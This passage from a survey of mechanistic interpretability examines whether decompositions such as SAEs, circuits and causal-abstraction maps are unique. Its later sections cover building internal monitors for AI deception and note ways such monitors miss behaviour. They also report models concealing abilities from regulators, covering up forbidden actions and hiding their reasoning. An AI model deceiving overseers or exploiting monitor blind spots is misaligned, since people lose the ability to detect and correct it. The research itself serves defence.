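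This unification is weaker evidence for TPRs than it first appears, because the agreement among the four methods mostly doesn't bear on whether fillers and roles are separate parts. Analogies, SAEs and patching need only the contribution of each filler-role pair, which an account that stores an unrelated vector for each pair also provides. In the patching experiment, the filler vectors had 128 numbers and the role vectors had four, while the sentences used 77 nouns, five verbs and three roles, so the formula could have stored a separate entry for every pair. Better evidence of separate parts comes from the constructed probes, which use the same filler vectors for different positions, and from an exploratory test in which formulas generalized to pairs withheld from training.

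The fit is also incomplete. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors in the language models, and more than 90% in the models designed to represent sentences. The rest might be noise, or it might have structure that a list of subject, verb and object leaves out.

### Abstract and holistic at once

Some of what such a list leaves out may be specific to particular combinations. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words such as "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the vectors from its different contexts and split the average into four terms:

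M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what "walk" contributes in either class, and β(c) is what all verbs share. The interaction γ(i, c) is the remainder, specific to "walk" as a verb. The split is unique only because the method defines each term as a difference between averages. If we took the noun uses as the baseline instead, the same vectors would give different terms.

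In the last layer of six language models, the word itself made up 66–85% of this structure, the class 4–8% and the interaction 10–24%. For nouns used as subjects or objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5–9%. These shares exclude the effect of the particular context, which accounted for more than half of the variation in individual vectors. The interaction was not just noise, since Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses after removing the word's own term and the direction that all nouns or verbs share. Their accuracy was 94% in the largest Pythia model they tested, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that the models' representations are both abstract and holistic, with general parts as well as information tied to specific combinations.

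A TPR would also produce an interaction, without any holistic storage. Write each filler vector as the average filler plus a deviation, f₀ + δ, and each role vector as the average role plus a deviation, r₀ + ρ. Their product is

f₀ ⊗ r₀ + δ ⊗ r₀ + f₀ ⊗ ρ + δ ⊗ ρ

After multiplication by W, the first term (with the offset b) is the overall mean, the second is the word's contribution, the third is the class's contribution, and the last is the interaction. The part that Houghton and colleagues call specific to "walk" as a verb could therefore be stored separately for that combination, or it could be the regular result of binding "walk" to the role of verb. The size of the interaction is compatible with both.

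An interaction can also come from the network's architecture. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes had purely additive effects. Networks with a nonlinear step still developed a small interaction, statistically detectable in 45% of runs, compared with 5% expected by chance. Linear networks cannot develop one. To test whether the interaction in a language model is regular, researchers could fit a formula to most of the words in both classes, withhold the verb uses of a few words, and check whether the formula predicts the vectors for those uses.

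## Do causal tests single out one explanation?

A decomposition that fits a network's vectors may be only a convenient description of them. Researchers usually respond to this objection with causal interventions, such as constituent surgery. But constituent surgery works equally well with formulas that use different filler and role vectors, so it leaves some disagreements unresolved. How many remain depends on what counts as an explanation and how freely researchers may search the network for a place where an explanation fits.

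### Swapping a value between two inputs

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the ones digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we work out 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, we get 81. If the model works this way, some part of its vector should hold the carry. Replacing that part in the 27 + 64 prompt with its value from the 18 + 11 prompt should make the model answer 81.

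This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in one has the same effect as the matching change in the other.

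The network need not store the carry in a single neuron. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of coordinates called an alignment map. DAS converts the vector to the new coordinates, swaps one or a few of them, and converts it back. Training adjusts the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. In the original version, the map could only rotate the space.

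DAS starts with an algorithm and searches for where the network implements it. Other researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that is responsible for some behaviour, and then ask what the circuit computes. Barez and colleagues describe the two usual tests of a circuit. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only the circuit is active.

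### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a complete list. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They began with circuits, running every possible one as a network of its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, with activations on one side of a threshold counting as true and the rest as false. There were 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They then started from algorithms instead, taking two formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. After excluding mappings already covered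 by a broader one, they found 159 with perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Most of their explanations conflict by this definition, but it also covers some mild disagreements, as one can see from the detailed lists they printed for a second XOR network.

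One circuit in that network has 24 readings. In half of them, one neuron computes "neither input is true", and in the other half it computes "not both inputs are true". The neuron's activation is highest when neither input is true, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Both readings are possible because the threshold between true and false can go in either gap between these three levels. If an explanation could use three values, it would be that the neuron counts the true inputs, and both readings would follow from it.

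Interventions remove much of this freedom. In this network, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed the swap test, with 12 mappings in total. All 12 put "both are true", or its negation, in the same neuron, which rules out half of the 24 readings. Two of the formulas amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which differ only in which state of a neuron counts as true. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is true. The remaining choice is mostly between neurons that can each represent the same value, and if a network stores a value twice, both locations are correct. So for this network the causal test comes fairly close to singling out one explanation, and the larger counts elsewhere probably include many near-duplicates too.

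It would be wrong to dismiss the counts entirely, though. When the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose steeply:

| Starting point | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, then readings | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms, then mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had just one circuit with just one interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the team only examined circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

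### Would a larger network leave less room?

The swap test is easy to pass in such small networks. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so a mapping has to pass just 16 swaps for each variable, while a test on a language model can use thousands of sentences. A language model also has to do many things with the same neurons, which might leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks of width three to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they increased the number of gates to four, then did not change significantly.

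They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow final part with three neurons per layer. The final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This shows that a wide network can contain a narrow one with many valid circuits, but it is weaker evidence about networks without such a bottleneck.

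Researchers can run exhaustive tests on only a small selection of a language model's parts. The standard task is indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary". *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, in GPT-2 Small. It did the same in five models that shared an architecture and training recipe and differed only in their random seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 Small needed three heads for the task, while each of the other five needed two.

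So accurate behaviour does not determine the circuit across networks. But within each of the five models, exactly one pair among all 144 heads was enough. Asking for the smallest circuit of whole heads can therefore give a unique answer, at least with a fixed threshold for what counts as enough.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Switching off neurons by setting them to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than switching them off by giving them values from other inputs.

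*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some different circuits must produce nearly the same result. If the model prefers its answer by some margin, these small differences don't change its prediction. A more confident model has a wider margin, so it should tolerate more alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the neuron experiments. But the proof concerns sets of connections throughout a model and the experiments concern subsets of one neuron group, so they may not describe the same thing.

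Some explanations that seem to compete explain different behaviours. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. Two circuits can therefore both be right, each for its own variant, and it is a mistake to treat the task as a single behaviour.

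### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues' mappings all link variables to groups of neurons. An alignment map is far more flexible, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and given a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

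The most important assumptions are that a network's vectors never lose information about the input, and that at every layer some vector would produce each possible output. Roughly, the map can then work as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the vector, calculates the algorithm's value at that point, and stores that value in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map picks a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. The match is perfect, but the map has carried out the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

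They also showed that a neural network can learn such maps from data. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for indirect object identification that first determines which of two name patterns a sentence follows. Only the larger models can do the task, but with a nonlinear map, IIA was perfect even for models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

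A linear map gave more sensible results, with IIA that roughly followed the model's own performance. This may suggest that the model's real variables are linear, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. That is some support for linear maps, but researchers who search only with linear maps would miss a counterexample.

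Testing a map on new data is a better check than examining its shape. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than the role names play in a sentence. This test would have shown that the perfect scores were misleading.

The map's flexibility also makes failures hard to interpret. In another experiment, IIA for one algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network's vectors contained the relevant value and that the map was too small to extract it. So a low score may result from the limits of the search rather than from the network.

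### Dormant pathways

The problem remains when the map is restricted to rotations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the network normally leaves unused.

Their example is a network that copies a number x. It has three neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third does the copying. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. If we run the network on 1 but swap in the third neuron's activation from 5, the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as it should be.

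But we can also swap the sum of the first two neurons. The sum changes from 1 to 5 and their difference stays at 1, so the two activations become 3 and 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as before. The information came from the first neuron but reached the output through the second, which carries nothing in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to find a direction in the feedforward network of layer 8 that seemed to encode which of the two names comes first. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but swapping all the activations there did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average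 the model came to prefer the wrong name. After the same removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third neuron in the copying network, the one Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. When they removed the part of that neuron's direction that cannot affect the output and repeated the swap, they got 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the genuine direction too.

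This calculation needs a correction because the removal shortens the direction, and a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. In this network, restoring the length removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger. The corrected swap gives 5 for both this direction and the supposedly illusory one. Both directions therefore pass the test with the correction and fail without it, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot tell them apart here.

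The two groups disagree less about this example than they appear to. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the three coordinates makes the illusory direction take the role of the third neuron, so the distinction in the toy network is artificial. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways. Both accounts of the toy network are correct. Makelov and colleagues think real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

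Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result, where the swap in the feedforward network changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. A fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference for that name without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Still, a researcher who judged explanations by IIA would have rejected this direction, so the experiment does not show that high IIA scores can mislead.

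Sutter and colleagues come closer to showing that in their 2026 experiments. They define a parasite feature as a link between two directions that the network itself does not connect. The first direction separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the vector along the second changes the output. An alignment map can join the two, so that a difference along the first moves the vector along the second. They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the groups are compact enough and far enough apart, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

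To test this, they invented a rule that no English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched a Pythia model for a variable that implements the rule, checking whether swapping in the gender of another subject changed the number of the verb. The swaps had limited success with rotations but worked well with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, although the model has no such rule.

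Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so the team next tested one that researchers do propose, the carry in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not locate the carry. The slightly more flexible map could, and its swaps changed the tens digit as the school method predicts. Two findings suggest that this variable is a parasite. First, the map could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition requires. Second, deleting the two-dimensional plane that the map had found lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%.

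The second finding is not decisive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. The carry is also a harder case than gender and verbs, because carrying a one adds ten to the answer, so the two directions are related in meaning even if the model doesn't connect them there. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently. The dispute with Wu and colleagues depends on this definition, since a link that researchers can use but the network does not is still a fact about the network. Whether it is an illusion depends on what researchers claimed in their explanation.

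### What a successful swap establishes

A successful swap shows that researchers can control the output by changing a particular part of the vector, at least for the kinds of input they tested. That is enough for steering a model. The result also counts against explanations that predict a different output. In the second XOR network, swaps eliminated 52 of the 56 formulas and settled which neuron holds "both are true". But a successful swap does not show that the network uses that part of the vector the same way when nobody intervenes.

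That further claim needs other evidence. Deleting the part tests whether the behaviour depends on it, but the result is harder to interpret if the behaviour survives, because backup heads in language models contribute more when researchers remove the important ones (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). The swapped vector should also resemble vectors that the network produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push vectors outside their natural range, where hidden pathways can make a false hypothesis look correct. Checking for this can still miss a parasite feature, which may push the vector to a place that the network reaches with other inputs.

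Some criteria include stricter requirements in their definitions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a form of causal abstraction with a separate condition for each step of the algorithm, so agreement on the final output is not enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits with mathematical guarantees, for example that a circuit agrees with the model over a whole region of inputs or that it is minimal. Its experiments are on vision models. Minimality rules out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it can decide between two very different explanations when one has only one more neuron than the other.

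Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask only that researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a causal claim and explain what would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on these assumptions. For the carry in Llama, one such assumption would be that the map may only rotate the space, and the conclusion depends entirely on it.

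One kind of ambiguity is harmless to causal claims. A concept may occupy a block of several coordinates whose axes are arbitrary, like the plane that holds the days of the week. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that changing the coordinates inside such blocks, or rearranging the coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction that assigns one concept to each block. Researchers have to update their record of which coordinates belong to which concept and swap whole blocks. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction. For example, suppose one coordinate holds A and another holds B. If the first is replaced with "A XOR B", setting A to a fixed value requires knowing B.

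Two researchers who find the same plane but choose different axes for it can therefore agree on what an intervention means. The theorem assumes that the original abstraction is correct, and it carries over a parasite feature just as it does a real one.

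## Should interpretability methods assume one true decomposition?

Good fits, repeated training runs and causal tests rule out many decompositions but usually leave more than one. People who build interpretability tools have to decide whether to look for a single correct list of parts, accept several, or work on something that doesn't depend on the answer. The choice matters in practice for a monitor that reads one feature inside a language model and raises an alarm when the model seems to deceive its user. Sharkey and colleagues hope that watching internal representations could help detect deception or sabotage before a company releases a model.

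### A monitor for deception

Suppose a model represents each statement it makes with two numbers, one for whether the statement is false and one for whether the model intends to mislead. (Real models don't represent these properties so neatly.) An honest statement is (0, 0), a lie is (1, 1), and a joke is (1, 0) because it is false but not meant to mislead.

Two researchers train dictionaries on text that contains only these three kinds of statement. One gets the directions "falsehood", (1, 0), and "intent", (0, 1). The other gets "falsehood" and "lie", (0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the one with "lie" has the lower sparsity penalty because it represents a lie with one latent at activation 1.41, while the one with "intent" uses two latents whose activations total 2.

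A model that misleads someone with a true statement by leaving out the fact that matters is still deceiving them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) explains that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which a person can do without saying anything false.

| What the model does | Vector | Reading of "intent" | Reading of "lie" |
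|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a lie | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Tells a joke | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Misleads with a true statement | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |

A monitor on "intent" gives the same reading for the misleading truth as for the lie. The dictionary with "lie" cannot represent the misleading truth, (0, 1), without negative amounts of a feature. Its closest approximation uses "lie" at half its usual reading, so an alarm with a higher threshold would miss it. The training text doesn't favor either dictionary. Only the sparsity penalty does, and here it selects the one that makes the worse monitor.

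### Are there joints to find?

Realists think that a network has natural parts and that a method that misses them is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim, in an image from Plato, as "carving neural networks at their joints". For a realist, there is a fact about whether the model in the example uses "intent" or "lie", and the sparsity penalty is a poor guide to it. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that an SAE's latents depend on its training text, so the concept someone wants to monitor may have no latent. Realists respond to such failures by looking for better methods.

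Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend realism with the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. According to this argument, scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. A network that handles new inputs well resembles such a theory, so its internal structure probably matches something in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations act as representations, it is probably close to the network's own way of computing. They call that way of computing the "ur-explanation" and conclude that it is unique.

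The argument supports approximate truth better than it supports uniqueness. Predictive success is no reason to prefer one of two equally successful theories. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of a faithful explanation has the same weakness, because it is based on how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations. The dictionary with "intent" and the one with "lie" both match perfectly on lies and jokes. Success also has to be surprising to count as evidence, and a perfect score is unsurprising when the alignment map is flexible enough to fit an algorithm to random weights.

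A realist can reply that the two versions of mechanics are one theory in two notations, and that only what they share is real. In a tensor product representation, the equivalent decompositions would share the contribution of each filler in its role, since researchers can change the separate filler and role vectors without changing any prediction. This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a unique list of parts with a unique structure that several lists describe.

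In October 2026, Cammarata defended realism in a very different way, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons were the right parts all along. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, had earlier helped to establish the opposite view, that superposition groups concepts in a neuron almost arbitrarily, so the grouping reveals almost nothing. Early evidence seemed to support that opposite view. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

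Cammarata now blames the tools and the architectures. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.)

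If this holds up, it helps with uniqueness, because a network's neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed or dictionary size. Cammarata trained versions of the image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. SAE latents also split as the dictionary grows, but the researcher sets their level of detail, whereas each network's neurons have their own.

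The essay presents a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Some parts of a network, such as the residual stream, also have no neurons that would favor one set of coordinates.

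Another of Nanda's worries applies to monitors. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Labeling each neuron correctly would then offer no protection, because the danger would lie in the combination.

### Different parts for different purposes

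Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only one that contains the real mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Explanatory pluralism is the view that understanding often requires several models, each suited to a different aim. On this view, researchers are troubled when a larger SAE splits one latent into several only because they assume that one level of detail must be right.

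Deception supports pluralism about the grain of decomposition. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all conceal information. One detects regulators and hides the model's ability to write malware from them, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and urges emergency care instead. A monitor for "concealment" would flag all three, but a developer should remove only the malware circuit. The right grain depends on what the monitor is for, and no fact about the network could settle it.

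Pluralism is much less convincing for rival decompositions at the same grain. The levels in biology fit inside one another, like Frege's battalions and companies, but two SAEs that differ only in their random seed do not. They have the same size, training text and purpose, yet more than half of their latents can differ. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations often coexist because they have different goals or simplify in different ways. To exclude this pluralist explanation, they held both the goal and the kind of simplification fixed. Many explanations still passed their tests, although some were near-duplicates.

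A pluralist has two replies. The first is that a network could have two sets of parts at the same level of detail if each explains something different, since Williams and colleagues allow models that cut across one another as well as models that nest. The letters and their sum and difference are an example when one layer names the letters and another reverses them. The second is that some rival decompositions are only different notations. Neither reply covers a pair like "intent" and "lie" in a monitor, which serve the same purpose but give different readings. Williams and colleagues would judge such decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires an experiment that favours one of the two, and a realist would ask for the same experiment.

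### Choosing what works

Pragmatists don't ask which decomposition is true. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to find another way to identify canonical units or to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up a model's vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Someone who wants a deception monitor would train several dictionaries, test a latent from each on labelled examples, and keep the latent that performs best.

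One advantage of this policy is that it can give us evidence against using dictionaries at all. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's survey of the field, reports that attempts to use such feature maps for tasks like lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a similar lesson. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on AI safety, with experiments to measure progress. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognized tests as tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

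A pragmatic choice of decomposition is only as good as the test used to make it. On a test set of lies and jokes, the monitors for "intent" and "lie" both score perfectly, and they differ only on statements that are true but misleading. For deception, the cases that matter most may be ones nobody has thought to collect. Standard scores don't solve this problem, since SAEs whose directions had to stay near random starting points scored almost as well as ordinary ones. A pragmatist can add unfamiliar kinds of deception to the test, but choosing them requires some idea of how the model represents deception.

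Anthropic's interpretability team also moved towards near-term uses. For years it mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that more incidents need investigation, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a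 model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The team is no longer waiting for a unique decomposition, but its change of priorities is not evidence that none exists.

Some newer tools don't use a fixed list of parts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents one such tool, motivated partly by the fact that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the vector. Lindsey writes that tools which translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

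These tools also have a non-uniqueness problem, in a different form. Training rewards a description only for how well the vector can be reconstructed from it, with no direct incentive for faithfulness. Two descriptions may produce the same vector even though only one mentions an intention to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Such checks are more important here than with SAEs because a fluent sentence is easier to believe than a list of latents.

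### Reproducibility first

Song and colleagues want researchers to prioritize and report agreement between training runs. Nelson and colleagues treat such agreement as a bare minimum and redesigned the SAE to meet the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. The case for this position is strong because the requirement is modest. If two auditors examine the same model with the same method and only one of them finds a latent for deception, neither can tell whether the model or the random seed is responsible. A rerun also takes little work compared with proving that a feature is real. Some latents in the GPT-2 study almost never reappeared in other runs, and nobody should base a monitor on one of those without knowing that.

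However, a method can give the same wrong answer every time. In the monitor example, both researchers would get "lie" if their training fully minimized the penalty, so comparing their results would not reveal the blind spot. Designers can also increase agreement by restricting what an SAE may learn. The weight penalty on Pythia-70M did this but eliminated most latents, and the lost features may include rare ones such as deception.

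When a concept is spread evenly around a circle, runs should agree on the plane that contains the circle rather than on single latents. A method that returned the same directions in that plane every time would only be following a convention. A requirement that results recur across runs should therefore state what is supposed to recur. It then works well as a filter, and anyone who reports a part that doesn't recur should explain why.

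### Guessing the form and testing it

McCoy and colleagues hypothesize that a network binds fillers to roles, then test that hypothesis. Every method assumes some form (SAEs assume sparse sums of directions, and Cammarata assumes neurons), but a structural hypothesis makes it easier to see how the assumption could fail, as the assumption of left-to-right roles did for the list-reversing networks.

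The approach also suggests a better test for the monitor. A researcher might propose that the model's vector is the sum of one contribution for falsehood and another for intent. The honest statement, the lie and the joke then predict the vector for a misleading truth, although the researcher has not used any examples of one:

(1, 1) − (1, 0) + (0, 0) = (0, 1)

If the model's vectors for real misleading truths are near (0, 1), the hypothesis passes the test, and the dictionary with "lie" can't describe those vectors. If they are somewhere else, the researcher learns that this account of deception is wrong before building a monitor on it.

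The weakness of a structural test is that someone has to think of the right hypothesis. Roles and fillers are natural for lists and sentences, because linguists have studied word order and grammar for a long time, but there is no comparable theory of what a model represents when it deceives someone. Even if a hypothesis passes the test, others may pass too, since a richer role scheme can imitate a simpler one. Using an SAE to suggest hypotheses and a structural test to check them seems better than using either alone.

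### Differences that a monitor can ignore

Some differences between decompositions don't affect what a monitor can detect. If a latent in one SAE activates twice as strongly as its counterpart in another, its alarm needs twice the threshold. If a larger SAE splits a "deception" latent into "lying about facts" and "hiding an ability", a monitor that watches both can do the same job as one that watches the original.

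The choice of axes within a plane is harmless only if the monitor covers the whole plane. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, and one run gives the model's vector there the coordinates (3, 4). A second run might use the axes (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which give the same vector the coordinates (0, 5). A monitor on the first axis would read 3 in the first run and 0 in the second, while a monitor that measures the vector's length in the plane would read 5 in both.

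Other disagreements can make the monitor miss behaviour it should catch. With absorption, a latent for deception could fail to activate on lies about test results because a more specific latent activates instead. With feature sharding, a monitor that tracks one of two near-duplicate latents misses inputs that activate only the other. A rerun may also produce no latent for deception, which is not evidence that the model is honest.

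Steering experiments can also mislead the designer of a monitor. If steering a model along some direction makes it lie, that direction might still be inactive when the model lies without steering, because it might be a parasite feature or part of a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. Researchers therefore have to check the direction's readings on deception that they did not induce by steering.

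### What a paper should state

Lin and Liu's proposal that researchers disclose the assumptions behind causal claims can be extended to decompositions. Five assumptions matter most.

A paper should state whether the parts in its decomposition are neurons, directions active in positive amounts, whole planes, or fillers bound to roles. It should also state where in the network they occur and the reasons for expecting that form. For example, a paper on a monitor should specify "a direction in the residual stream of layer 20, active in positive amounts" rather than "the deception feature," so that another team can test the claim.

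Researchers need to quantify the grain of a decomposition and explain why they chose it. For an SAE, this means reporting the dictionary size, the usual number of active latents, and how the part changes in a larger or smaller dictionary. If "deception" splits into several latents, readers need to know whether the monitor covers all of them.

Every decomposition permits some ambiguities, and a paper should list the ones it treats as harmless. Changes in order and scale are uncontroversial. A rotation within a plane or a change of filler vectors may also be harmless, but only for conclusions that don't depend on the particular axes or vectors. No harmless change relates the dictionaries with "intent" and "lie", so a paper that reports one should explain what rules out the other.

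To measure stability, researchers should retrain the dictionary with several seeds, on different text if possible, and report how often the part they rely on comes back. An average over the whole dictionary is not enough, since common latents can keep it high even when a rare one disappears. Researchers should also state the matching rule, because it can greatly change the share of latents that match.

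Finally, a paper should state its purpose, because that determines how much ambiguity is acceptable. For steering, it may be enough that a direction reliably changes the output without unwanted side effects. A monitor has to activate on the right inputs, including kinds of deception that were absent from its training text. An investigator who reports that a model intended to deceive someone is making a claim about what the model represented and used. That claim needs evidence against the other decompositions that would explain the same vectors without that intention.
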